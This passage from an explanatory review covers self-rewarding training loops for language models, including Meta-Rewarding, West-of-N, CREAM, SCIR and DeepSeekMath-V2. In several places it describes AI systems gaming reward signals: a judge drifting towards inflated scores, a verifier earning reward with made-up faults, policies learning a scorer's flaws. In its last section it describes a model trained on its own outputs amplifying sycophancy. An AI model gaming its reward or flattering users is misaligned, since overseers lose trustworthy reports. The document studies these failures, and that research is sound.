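Meta-Rewarding raised the score from 22.9% to 39.4%, while the loop without judge training reached 35.5%, so about three-quarters of the rise needed no judge training. The researchers trained the judge only in rounds one and two, yet the two loops were less than a point apart after round three, and most of the final lead appeared in round four. Meta-Rewarding also used a stronger length rule in that round, with $\rho$ at 0.4 against 0.1, although raising the other loop's setting to 0.3 took it only to 35.8%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without, each with a confidence interval of about plus or minus two points. Judge training probably helped the policy, but how much is unclear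 from these figures.

### What the judge learned

The judge itself did less well. After one round of training, the meta-judge had mostly stopped evaluating the judgements and was comparing their final scores instead.

| Meta-judge's habit | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the judgement with the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| Bias towards the first position, all comparisons | 43.9% | 68.1% |
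| Bias towards the first position, when both judgements gave the same score | 47.8% | 87.8% |

Suppose the judge has scored the tidy 70-minute answer to the train question eleven times, with scores ranging from 2 to 4. When it gave 2, the judge had detected the error. A meta-judge that nearly always prefers the higher score will accept the judgement that gave 4 and reject the one that gave 2, regardless of whether the train really takes 90 minutes. DPO will then train the judge to overlook the mistake.

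The mean score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds of training. The researchers measured this on responses from the original model, so the rise reflects a change in the judge rather than in the responses. The scale stops at 5, and scores clustered near the maximum separate responses poorly. The judge also began giving scores of 4.75 or 4.9, although its instructions called for whole numbers. The researchers note that this preserved some distinctions. They also say that position bias hindered further improvement in round three, despite the reversed comparisons and the weighting.

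The researchers tested the judge against human rankings of 580 responses to 190 held-out Open Assistant prompts. Agreement was 62.8% for the original model, 57.7% after one round of training, 66.6% after two, and 63.0% after four. The researchers suspect the later drop came from a mismatch between the human responses in the test and the model's own responses, on which it had been training. Rounds three and four also included no judge training, so the skill may simply have faded while the model trained on other things.

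Comparisons with GPT-4 leave it unclear whether training the judge improves its judgments. On 170 pairs of the original model's responses, the final Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time and the final ordinary self-rewarding judge 53.0%, but with so few pairs each figure has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. In another test, each judge picked the best and worst of seven responses, and GPT-4 then judged the same pairs. By round four, GPT-4 agreed with the Meta-Rewarding judge 64.5% of the time and with the judge that had no special training 64.4% of the time.

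The policy kept improving on its benchmarks even though its judge became more biased and ended up about as close to human opinion as it started. This may be because picking the best and worst of seven responses doesn't require a very good judge.

### Reward models that label their own pairs

Researchers have long trained models on pseudo-labels, which are labels the models themselves produced. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) found that the plain version of this method did not improve a reward model. They trained a preference model on half of a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, used it to label pairs of new summaries, and then trained a new reward model on the human and machine labels together. Accuracy on held-out human comparisons fell from 70.9% to 70.2%.

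They addressed this by labeling only selected pairs. The policy writes 64 summaries of a post, and the preference model picks the best and the worst through a knockout tournament. Only those two become a training pair, so the method is called "West-of-N" (best-of-N plus worst-of-N). Accuracy then rose to 72.5%. Across their datasets, this improved the reward model at least as much as adding a similar quantity of human comparisons.

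Pace and colleagues offer a theorem for why pairing the best- and worst-scored responses works. If the preference model's probabilities are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, then with enough responses to choose from, the label on the chosen pair is correct with probability at least $1-2\epsilon$. For example, an error of at most 0.1 guarantees a probability of at least 80%. The error bound is a demanding condition, because picking extremes also picks out the largest errors. Pace and colleagues looked for signs that choosing from larger pools exploited the preference model's errors and found none with pools of up to 64 responses.

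The procedure was also run repeatedly. After reinforcement learning against the new reward model, the updated policy wrote new summaries, the latest reward model picked the best and worst, and another reward model was trained on those pairs. Human comparisons always made up half of the training set. The accuracy gains on human data shrank with repetition, but the responses that successive reward models picked as the best of 64 kept getting better.

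Pace and colleagues explain that the human data compare summaries the policy would rarely write, so the accuracy test measures the reward model on the kind of summary it no longer scores in use. This is plausible, so falling accuracy on an old human test set isn't enough to establish drift. But the evidence for the better picks comes from two model raters, GPT-4 and a small model trained on the held-out human comparisons, and the small model agreed with people only about 71% of the time on this dataset. A panel of human readers would have been a stronger check.

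Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked on a different weakness of pseudo-labels, which is that they change with the model's mood from one pass to the next. The critic in *ConsistRM* is a generative reward model: it reads two responses, writes a critique of each and names the better one. It judges each pair eight times on every pass through the data. The method averages the eight verdicts, counting one response as +1 and the other as −1. It also averages the labels that it gave the same pair on earlier passes, and the new label is the sign of the sum:

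$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sgn}\big(s_{\text{now}} + s_{\text{memory}}\big)$$

On the fourth pass over the train question, five of the eight current verdicts favour the tidy 70-minute answer and three favour the correct 90-minute one. If a verdict for the correct answer counts as +1 and a verdict for the other as −1, the current average is −0.25. Three of the four remembered labels favoured the correct answer, so the memory term is +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the label stays with 90 minutes. If the remembered labels had been mistaken, the same arithmetic would have preserved the mistake.

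Reinforcement learning then rewards each verdict with +1 if it matches the label, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 if the sum is exactly zero. A critique gets an extra 0.1 if it reaches the labelled verdict and closely resembles the model's other critiques.

The method raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, from 70.9 to 73.5 across five reward-model benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on the human labels reached 72.5. Without the memory, the average was 70.4, slightly below the untrained model's. The share of pseudo-labels that matched the human labels rose from 80.25% to 91.5% over 320 training steps. Position bias fell, whereas it rose in Meta-Rewarding. On two of the benchmarks, the smaller Qwen3-4B gave the right verdict in both response orders 65.2% of the time after training, up from 59.9%.

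Two features of the set-up made ConsistRM's task easier. First, although Liang and colleagues describe the training as free of human annotation, they used the human labels to remove pairs that the model already judged correctly all eight times. Second, the pairs were fixed, so no policy was writing new responses and learning what the critic scored highly. The critic began with labels that were right four times in five and made them more consistent, which is much easier than staying accurate while a policy trains against it.

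### When a known answer marks the critic

Known answers can show that the critic is wrong, which its own votes can't reliably do. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used known answers in *Critique-RL*, where the critic has a slightly different job. It reads an attempt at a mathematics problem by another model, the actor, judges whether it is correct, and writes advice for the actor's next attempt. Training updates the critic and leaves the actor unchanged.

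Xi and colleagues found that rewarding the critic based on whether the second attempt is correct produces poor critics. Depending on how they weighted this reward, the critic either left wrong answers alone or fixed more of them but also made more right answers wrong. Its verdicts improved on either correct or incorrect attempts, but not on both.

They therefore split the training into two stages. In stage one, the critic earns a reward only when its verdict matches the known answer. Stage two also rewards a correct second attempt, while still rewarding correct verdicts and applying a KL penalty for moving away from the stage-one critic. They then repeated both stages and got these results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

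| | Correct after second attempt | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Critic before reinforcement learning | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Iteration 1, stage one | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Iteration 1, stage two | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Iteration 2, stage one | 49.5% | 85.0% |
| Iteration 2, stage two | 51.0% | 86.5% |

Both columns are scored against known answers to test problems, so the check doesn't rely on the critic's own verdicts. The second iteration raised accuracy by 2.4 points and the share of correct verdicts by 3.7 points, both smaller gains than in the first iteration. But the results come from only one small model on one dataset, and because the actor never changed, the critic was given much the same mistakes both times.

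The trained critic's accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of problem. In a separate experiment with a stronger actor, a 7B critic trained with reinforcement learning gave correct verdicts on 93.0% of attempts at MATH problems and 51.1% of attempts at TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions that includes physics and finance. Without reinforcement learning, the critic scored 24.4% on TheoremQA, so some of the skill carried over. Still, testing the critic only on MATH would have greatly overstated its general accuracy.

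Xi and colleagues also tried news summaries, which have no known correct answers, so they used a separate reward model's scores instead. The critic's average error, measured against those scores, fell from 2.77 points to 0.98. That drop could just as well have come from copying the reward model's mistakes.

### Task scores for a moving policy

In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) update the critic alongside the policy at every step. Their system, ECHO, trains agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many actions. It uses four environments, each with an official scoring rule: a simulated shopping site (WebShop), a text-based household (ALFWorld), a virtual science laboratory (SciWorld) and a question-answering environment with a search tool (DeepSearch).

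The policy attempts a task and receives its official score. The critic, which starts as a separate copy of the same base model, reads the attempt and the score and writes eight pieces of advice. The policy tries again once for each piece of advice, and the environment scores the new attempts. The policy's reward is the new score. The critic's reward depends on the improvement:

$$r = \ln \frac{1 - s_{\text{before}} + 0.1}{1 - s_{\text{after}} + 0.1}$$

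Scores run from 0 to 1, and the logarithm gives the critic more reward for improvements near the top. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. Without the logarithm, the critic would get little reward for finding the small faults that remain in a nearly perfect attempt.

The critic doesn't decide what counts as success, and its instructions state that the official score is final. It can give useless advice, but it can't make the standard more lenient the way the judge in Meta-Rewarding did.

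Li and colleagues also ran the system with the critic frozen. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B.

| | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| ECHO, frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| ECHO, updated critic | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

Freezing the critic lowered scores by 8.3 points on average, and by 6.0 points in the same comparison on Qwen2.5-7B. In SciWorld, both models did far worse with a frozen critic than with no critic.

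The researchers attribute this to changes in the policy's mistakes. Early on, the agent hardly knows how to operate the environment, so general hints are enough. Later, it fails because of flaws in its long plans, and the same hints are noise. The updated critic's advice did become more specific. An outside model classified 13% of it as fine-grained early in WebShop training and 42% late in training.

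The frozen critic seems to have been an ordinary base model with no training as a critic, so its poor results could be due to that lack of training as much as to its becoming outdated. On WebShop, it did well early and then fell behind, which fits the researchers' explanation that it became outdated. A critic trained halfway and then frozen would be a better test.

To check whether the advice itself improved second attempts, Li and colleagues compared attempts made with and without it. Late in WebShop training, retrying without advice raised the score by 0.23 points on average, and retrying with advice raised it by 7.54. They again measured improvement by the official score, and they acknowledge that if the score is flawed, both models will learn its flaws. They suspect a mild case of this in DeepSearch, where the scorer is very sensitive to the format of an answer. ECHO's rapid early gains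 there may have come from the critic correcting the format.

### From expert grades to automatic ones

A proof has no final answer to check it against, so for a long time the only reliable critic was a mathematician. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek alternated between training a proof verifier and a proof generator, and gradually stopped using mathematicians' labels.

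The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Experts scored an initial sample of proofs in the same way. During reinforcement learning, the verifier received a higher reward the closer its score was to the experts' score.

The verifier could still get the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and citing a fault that wasn't there. So experts also graded the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on those grades. The verifier's reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, so a right score with a made-up reason earns little. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. Part of that rise may just be the verifier learning to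 write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

Models often reach the right verdict on a proof without sound reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests how well models check advanced proofs, first scoring only the verdict and then also requiring sound reasons that point to the actual error. The stricter scoring lowered the models' average balanced F1, a combined measure of accuracy on valid and flawed proofs, by 9.0 points.

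The meta-verifier does much the same job as the meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding, but it learned from experts what a good analysis looks like. The meta-judge relied only on a prompt and whatever ability to judge accuracy the model already had.

The verifier then served as the reward model for the generator. As the generator improved, the mistakes in its proofs became harder to find, and the verifier needed to train on those proofs next. In each iteration, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first and then started the generator from the verifier's weights. The next verifier started from a checkpoint that could both verify and generate proofs. They labeled the new proofs as follows.

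1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times. The analysis stands if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If no reported fault survives checking, the proof receives a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to an expert.

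In the last two iterations, automatic labels completely replaced human ones, so the critic, first trained on outside evidence, was now trained on its own judgements. This is more defensible than it sounds because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, so the meta-verifier can be reliable on proofs where a single reading by the verifier is not. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no rate of agreement.

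A label of 1 can be unreliable because it means only that no analysis found a fault. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of spotting a fault, sixteen analyses will all miss it about 3% of the time. If the verifier cannot detect that kind of fault, they will all miss it every time, and the flawed proof will enter the training set labeled as perfect. General-purpose models do tend to miss faults. In AdvancedMathBench, gpt-oss-120b scored above 95% on valid proofs but only 32.0% on flawed ones under the strict count, and the best model reached 55.8%. Adding verifiers from other model families might help. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends this, along with outside validation where available.

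Shao and colleagues again used human experts to evaluate the finished system. The experts found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs they accepted as complete had also passed all 64 of the model's own checks, which is good evidence that the critic's approval indicated correctness on those problems. It is weaker evidence of what the updates contributed, since there was no run with a frozen verifier for comparison.

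### Rewriting the criteria

A critic's behaviour also depends on its instructions, which some recent systems update. These instructions are usually a rubric, a list of criteria for the critic to apply. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, uses explicit criteria for success and tool use both to generate its training data and to train the policy. It also describes EvoRubrics, which trains a rubric-writing model together with the policy, and Rubric ARM, which alternates between training the rubric writer and training the critic.

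*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) takes its evidence from completed agent runs, both successful and failed. A model reads reports of these runs and proposes new criteria, giving priority to failures that no existing criterion caught. It also makes criteria more precise when nearly every run triggers them. A proposal is worth keeping only if a judge applying it would answer differently for good runs and bad ones. The Meta-Rewarding judge did poorly by that standard once its average score passed 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to score good responses above bad ones.

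*Reward Engine* (2026) tests the critic before using it on counterexamples, which are cases chosen to expose its mistakes. It accepts a repair only if the critic still handles the cases accumulated so far, much as programmers rerun old tests after changing their code. It keeps the critic frozen while the critic is in use, so any update has to pass the tests before the new version can label anything.

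## Why can a critic trained on its own labels grow more confident in its errors?

Reward Engine tests a new critic on stored counterexamples, which requires knowing the right answers to them. A loop without such a test may label its data with the same model it is about to train. Any preference the model already has, however slight, then becomes a full-strength training label. Wang, He and colleagues derived this in *CREAM* to motivate a remedy, and the derivation holds whether the preference is right or wrong.

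### The label that costs least

Take two responses to one prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and let $m$ be the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. The policy's own preference for $y_1$ is then $\sigma(m)$. The DPO loss depends on which response carries the accepted mark:

$$-\log \sigma(m) \;\text{ if } y_1 \text{ is accepted}, \qquad -\log \sigma(-m) \;\text{ if } y_2 \text{ is accepted}$$

*CREAM* treats the choice of label as part of the optimisation. Each round first holds the model fixed and picks the labels that minimise the loss, then holds the labels fixed and trains the model. Because $\sigma$ rises with $m$, the first loss is smaller whenever $m$ is positive. The label with the smallest loss therefore always marks the response that the model already favours as accepted. A loop that ranks responses by implicit reward assigns the same label.

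Suppose that the model scores the tidy 70-minute answer to the train question 0.1 higher than the correct 90-minute one, which is a 52.5% preference. Labelling the 70-minute answer as better gives a loss of 0.64, and labelling the 90-minute answer as better gives a loss of 0.74, so the loop chooses the first label. If training then widens the margin to 2, the preference rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13, even though nobody has checked the subtraction.

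The model can grow more confident in its errors because its preferences are rounded to binary labels. A 52.5% preference and a 99% preference produce the same label, which DPO treats as certain. If an outside judge labelled a pair the other way when the model's margin was 2, the loss would be 2.13, which would strongly correct the mistake. The model's own labels can't provide this correction because it never marks the response it prefers as rejected, so the loss is at most 0.69, the value for a tie.

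Wang, He and colleagues also prove that alternating between the two steps converges, because neither step can raise the loss and the loss can't fall below zero. The proof assumes the pairs are fixed, although each round draws new responses. Even on fixed pairs, convergence doesn't show that the labels are right, since a confident wrong label gives as low a loss as a confident right one.

### What the example leaves out

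An error on a single pair doesn't inevitably grow, because the model trains on thousands of pairs at once and what it learns from one carries over to others. If it labels most arithmetic questions correctly, training on those may reverse its preference on the train question before the next round. This is the main reason self-labelling can work. But if the same bias toward tidy working has produced many of the labels, the pairs reinforce the same mistake.

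A loop that selects the best and worst of five responses will usually train on margins wider than 0.1, so many of its labels reflect more than chance. The first implicit rewards also contain some human evidence, because *CREAM* measures them against the model as it was before any training on its seed examples, which people wrote. The first round of labels therefore favours whatever those examples made more probable. Later rounds add no human evidence.

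The derivation also covers only critics that label by implicit reward. If a critic writes out a score instead, the loss affects its judgements only indirectly. Those judgements can still get worse, as the rising scores in Meta-Rewarding showed.

Direct measurements of confidence mostly support this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tracked three self-improvement methods over several rounds and found that overconfidence grew. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between how sure a model is and how often it is right. A model that is 90% sure of a set of answers and gets 70% of them right has a gap of 20 points. Recalibrating the model after self-improvement removed much of this error, but in a self-labelling loop the model would already have trained on its overconfident labels.

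*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) identifies the same problem in reinforcement learning where the reward depends on the model's own confidence. Such rewards are too high for confident mistakes, and the excess grows as the reward and the policy become more closely coupled. Combining rewards from several different models improved results by 6.2% over the best method that used only an internal reward, and came within 3.6% of training on checkable answers.

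Another reason to distrust a model's confidence in its own work is that it can depend on who appears to have written the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that six open-weight models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as user input reduced the effect. The self-rewarding judging prompt already does something similar by pasting the response in as text to assess, so this bias may be weaker there.

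### Softening the labels

The remedy in *CREAM* is to stop treating every label as certain. The current model and the previous round's model each rank the same five responses by implicit reward. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, takes the number of response pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total. It runs from −1 to 1. The consistency rate rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

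$$C = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

Without ties, $C$ is the share of pairs on which the two models agree. The two critics that scored the four train responses earlier disagreed on three of six pairs, so for them $\tau$ is 0 and $C$ is 0.5. Wang, He and colleagues average $C$ over all the prompts in the round and use it to divide each label between the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -C \log \sigma(m) - (1-C)\log \sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}_C}{dm} = \sigma(m) - C$$

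Here $m$ is the margin of the accepted response over the rejected one. The slope is zero where $\sigma(m)$ equals $C$, so training widens the margin until the model's preference reaches $C$ and narrows it if the preference exceeds $C$. The margin settles at about 1 when $C$ is 0.73 and at about 2.4 when $C$ is 0.92. When $C$ is 0.5, the model learns to have no preference. With $C$ at 0.73, the preference for the 70-minute answer would still rise from 52.5%, but only to 73%.

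The paper derives this loss from a penalty on strong preferences. With weight $\lambda$, the penalty charges the model for both possible labels at once, which makes the total

$$-(1+\lambda)\log \sigma(m) - \lambda \log \sigma(-m)$$

Dividing by $1+2\lambda$ gives the soft-label loss with $C = (1+\lambda)/(1+2\lambda)$. When $\lambda$ is 0, there is no penalty and $C$ is 1, which gives the ordinary hard label. The paper's main text gives this value of $C$ as 0, which is a misprint.

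As $\lambda$ grows, this formula brings $C$ down towards one half but never below it, whereas the measured rate can fall below one half. The paper gives *CREAM*'s first-round rate as 0.73 in one place and 0.39 in another. At 0.39, minimizing the loss would make the model slightly prefer the response it had marked as rejected. Wang, He and colleagues consider 0.39 acceptable because they say it does not rely heavily on reversed preferences. The first comparison is also unusual because the previous model is the reference model, so its implicit rewards are all zero and the method ranks responses by its plain log-probabilities instead.

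### Results over repeated rounds

The main experiments used Llama 3 and Llama 2 models of about 7 billion parameters. The first round of training used about 3,400 human-annotated examples from Open Assistant and produced M1. Each later round drew on a pool of 21,000 prompts. Many of these were training questions, with the answers removed, from the five benchmarks that the researchers used for testing. The benchmarks cover science, everyday social situations and school mathematics, and all have known answers. The table gives Llama 3's average accuracy.

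| | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| M1 (seed examples only) | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| M2 | 80.99% | 81.72% |
| M3 | 80.71% | 83.37% |
| M4 | 79.32% | 83.65% |
| M5 | 75.55% | 83.08% |
| M6 | 68.59% | 82.73% |

Plain self-rewarding here means labelling by implicit reward with hard labels, so it is close to the process in the derivation. It helped slightly for one round and then made the model steadily worse. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 59.3%. *CREAM* peaked at M4 and then lost about a point. Judging by written scores averaged 77.2% at M3, worse than the implicit reward in this setting. The researchers attribute this to small models being poor judges.

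A comparison with outside labels shows how much of the decline comes from labeling errors. In one variant, a separately trained reward model, InternLM2, scored the responses with help from the benchmarks' correct answers. In another, the researchers kept soft labels but chose one value of $C$ by search instead of measuring it.

| Source of labels | Llama 3, M2 | Llama 3, M3 | Llama 2, M2 | Llama 2, M3 |
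|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.99% | 80.71% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| Soft labels, chosen $C$ | 80.89% | 81.29% | 48.22% | 49.95% |
| CREAM | 81.72% | 83.37% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| Outside reward | 83.09% | 82.12% | 58.86% | 59.35% |

Llama 2 started at 49.35% at M1. Its score fell nine points in two rounds of plain self-rewarding, but rose one point with *CREAM* and ten with outside labels. For this weaker model, softening the labels prevented most of the harm but supplied little of the missing information. Results were similar for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, though with no outside-label comparison. Its score went from 55.4% to 49.3% with plain self-rewarding and to 57.5% with *CREAM*.

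The results for Llama 3 are less straightforward. *CREAM* finished ahead of the model trained with an outside reward, which lost a point between M2 and M3, mainly because its GSM8K score fell from 80.8% to 76.0%. That model's labels drew on correct answers, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain every loss in later rounds. Repeated DPO may itself do some damage, which soft labels would also limit.

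It is also unclear how much the measured consistency contributes beyond making every label less certain. A chosen constant achieved nearly all of *CREAM*'s advantage over plain self-rewarding on Llama 2, but less than a quarter of it on Llama 3. Slower training isn't a full substitute either, since cutting the ordinary DPO loss to a quarter of its weight gave Llama 3 only 81.3% at M3.

One ablation casts doubt on the idea that consistency identifies unreliable labels. Standard *CREAM* uses a single average consistency rate for the whole round, so it softens good labels as much as bad ones. Giving each prompt its own rate should help if disagreement marks the bad labels, but accuracy at M3 fell from 83.4% to 82.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to noise, which is plausible because five responses give only ten pairs to compare. Even so, the version that works best acts more by making training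 cautious across the whole round than by singling out bad labels.

### Agreement between rounds is not accuracy

Suppose a critic has overrated tidy working since its first round. It will rank the 70-minute answer above the 90-minute one again this round, and its agreement with the last round will count as evidence that the label is sound. The more stable the bias, the closer $C$ gets to 1 and the harder the label becomes. Correcting an error lowers $C$. In the train example, the round-two critic was right to reverse the round-one ranking, but the reversal brought $C$ down to 0.5, and at that value the model would learn nothing from the better label.

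By the second comparison between rounds, *CREAM*'s consistency rate had reached 0.92. Yet Wang, He and colleagues report that its accuracy at ranking pairs of responses was no higher than 70% on either RewardBench, a public test of reward models, or self-generated pairs with known labels. A target of 70% would stop the margin at 0.85, while a target of 92% lets it reach 2.4. Consistency and accuracy weren't measured on exactly the same pairs, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the labels were still much too certain.

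Consistency can also rise simply because the model barely changes between rounds and so agrees with its predecessor about almost everything. Soft labels reduce how much the model changes, so part of the rise from 0.73 to 0.92 may only reflect these smaller changes.

If this objection is right, comparing the current model with something outside the loop should help. Wang, He and colleagues tried this for one round, replacing the previous model with the outside reward model when measuring consistency. Llama 2's average over the five benchmarks was 50.2% instead of 48.8%, while Llama 3's was almost unchanged, at 81.6% instead of 81.7%. An outside comparison seems to matter more for the model with weaker judgement. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) goes further by having GPT-5 assess the models' rewards as well as their answers when it tests plain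 self-rewarding and *CREAM* under attack.

Agreement does carry information when a critic starts out mostly right, as Liang and colleagues' critic did. Their method also raised the benchmark scores of two more models, Qwen3-14B by 1.3 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 1.6, though again they trained no policy against the critic.

### Two critics inside one model

A policy that writes verdicts and trains with DPO contains two critics, the written verdicts and the implicit reward, which can be compared with each other instead of with an earlier round. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared them in Mistral 7B over three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. They disagreed on 49.5% of new pairs in the first round and 52.5% in the third, about the same rate as if each had labelled the pairs at random.

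More surprisingly, they disagreed on 48% to 50% of the pairs that the model had just trained on. DPO teaches the implicit reward to reproduce those pairs' labels, which came from the previous model's written verdicts, so Zhou and colleagues read the disagreement as the current judge contradicting the previous one. They suggest that the judge has either improved and is correcting old mistakes, or has not improved enough to be reliable. The second explanation seems more likely for this model, because its written verdicts were right on only about 50% of the RewardBench pairs where it gave a clear preference. The implicit reward is therefore learning labels that are close to random, which is a different problem from a critic growing more confident in a fixed error.

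Their remedy, SCIR (self-consistent internal rewards), trains the two critics to agree. When one critic gives a response in a pair more than a 70% chance of being the better one, a penalty moves the other critic's prediction towards that judgment. Another term discourages predictions near 50%. DPO uses only the pairs on which both critics agree, and the labels update at every training step instead of once a round. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

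| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdicts | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% |
| Implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% |
| SCIR | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% |
| Outside reward model | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% |

SCIR did far better than the outside reward model. The researchers suggest this was because the policy had learned to write responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. On RewardBench, labels that both critics agreed on were more accurate than either critic's labels alone. So agreement between two different ways of judging seems to be better evidence that a label is correct than agreement between two rounds of the same one.

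Both critics still use a single set of weights, so their agreement doesn't remove a bias they share. For example, Zhou and colleagues note that internal reward models tend to favour longer responses. They added a separate penalty for length, but the average response length still rose from 953 to 1,941. The term that discourages indecision also makes the critics more confident wherever they agree, whether they are right or wrong. SCIR did not improve performance on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark with known answers. The final model scored 36.5% and the starting model 36.6%, although the researchers point out that their training prompts had little to do with mathematics.

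The second row of the table is evidence that self-confirming labels don't ruin a model in every setting, or at least not quickly, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of *CREAM*. Labelling by implicit reward with hard labels gained three and a half points over three rounds, while GSM8K stayed at about 37%. But the training was gentler than in *CREAM*, with half the learning rate and 4,000 prompts a round, and Llama 3's steep losses in *CREAM* came only after M4.

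### What the convergence theorem proves

Fu and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case for self-rewarding, and what their theorem shows depends on how it defines reward and success. The reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model, $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, rather than its implicit reward. The current model is also the reference for the next round's KL penalty. Putting both into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

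$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each ideal round thus raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1. When $\beta$ is 1, the power is 2. If the model starts by giving the wrong answer, 70 minutes, a probability of 60% and the 90-minute answer 40%, the wrong answer's probability rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds.

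The same process works well when the model's likeliest answer is correct. Suppose it gives the correct answer, 90 minutes, a probability of 40% and spreads the rest evenly over six different mistakes. One round raises the correct answer to 73% and a second raises it to 98%. This is useful because a model's likeliest answer can often be right even when most of its answers are wrong. Fu and colleagues also cite experiments in which log-probability rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. Whether the process helps overall depends on how often the likeliest answer is right at the start.

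The theorem bounds how often the process leaves the final model unsure of its own likeliest response. If $p_T(x)$ is the probability that the final model gives that response on prompt $x$, failure means that $p_T(x)$ is no higher than $1-\delta$:

$$P\big[p_T(x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{S + F_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad F_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

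The probability is over prompts, $n$ is the number of training pairs per round, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $\delta$ sets how much uncertainty counts as failure. The starting model's uncertainty is measured by $\kappa_0$, the average of one divided by the probability it gives its most likely response. This term appears only in $F_T$, which shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows, so a poor starting model has less effect after more rounds. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

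The remaining terms come from the assumptions. On every prompt and in every round, the model must give its most likely response a probability of at least $c$, and that response's log-probability must exceed the next most likely response's by at least $\gamma$. Training must also be able to reach the best policy. The theorem doesn't involve correctness, so it doesn't need to assume that the most likely response is correct. Under the theorem, 96% confidence in the answer "70 minutes" would count as near-success in the 60–40 example. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit any external preference.

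Two features of the bound also limit its usefulness for poor starting models. First, the definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. The part of the bound that fades, $F_T$, is therefore never larger than the part that stays, $S$. Second, $c$ is tiny for long responses. If a model gives the most likely token a probability of 90% at each of 200 steps, the whole response has a probability of less than one in a billion. With 5,000 pairs per round, $F_T$ would then shrink by less than a tenth of a percent per round, and the bound on the failure rate would be far above 100%. The theorem is much more informative for multiple-choice answers or single numbers, where $c$ can be large.

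### When repetition amplifies a trait

Repeatedly training a model on its own outputs may rarely amplify anything. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* with seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky") and a mystical, effusive style ("bliss"). An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated. They seeded a model with a trait by training it on a small set of examples, then trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if the score rose at least 15 points above the seeded model's in the fourth cycle or later.

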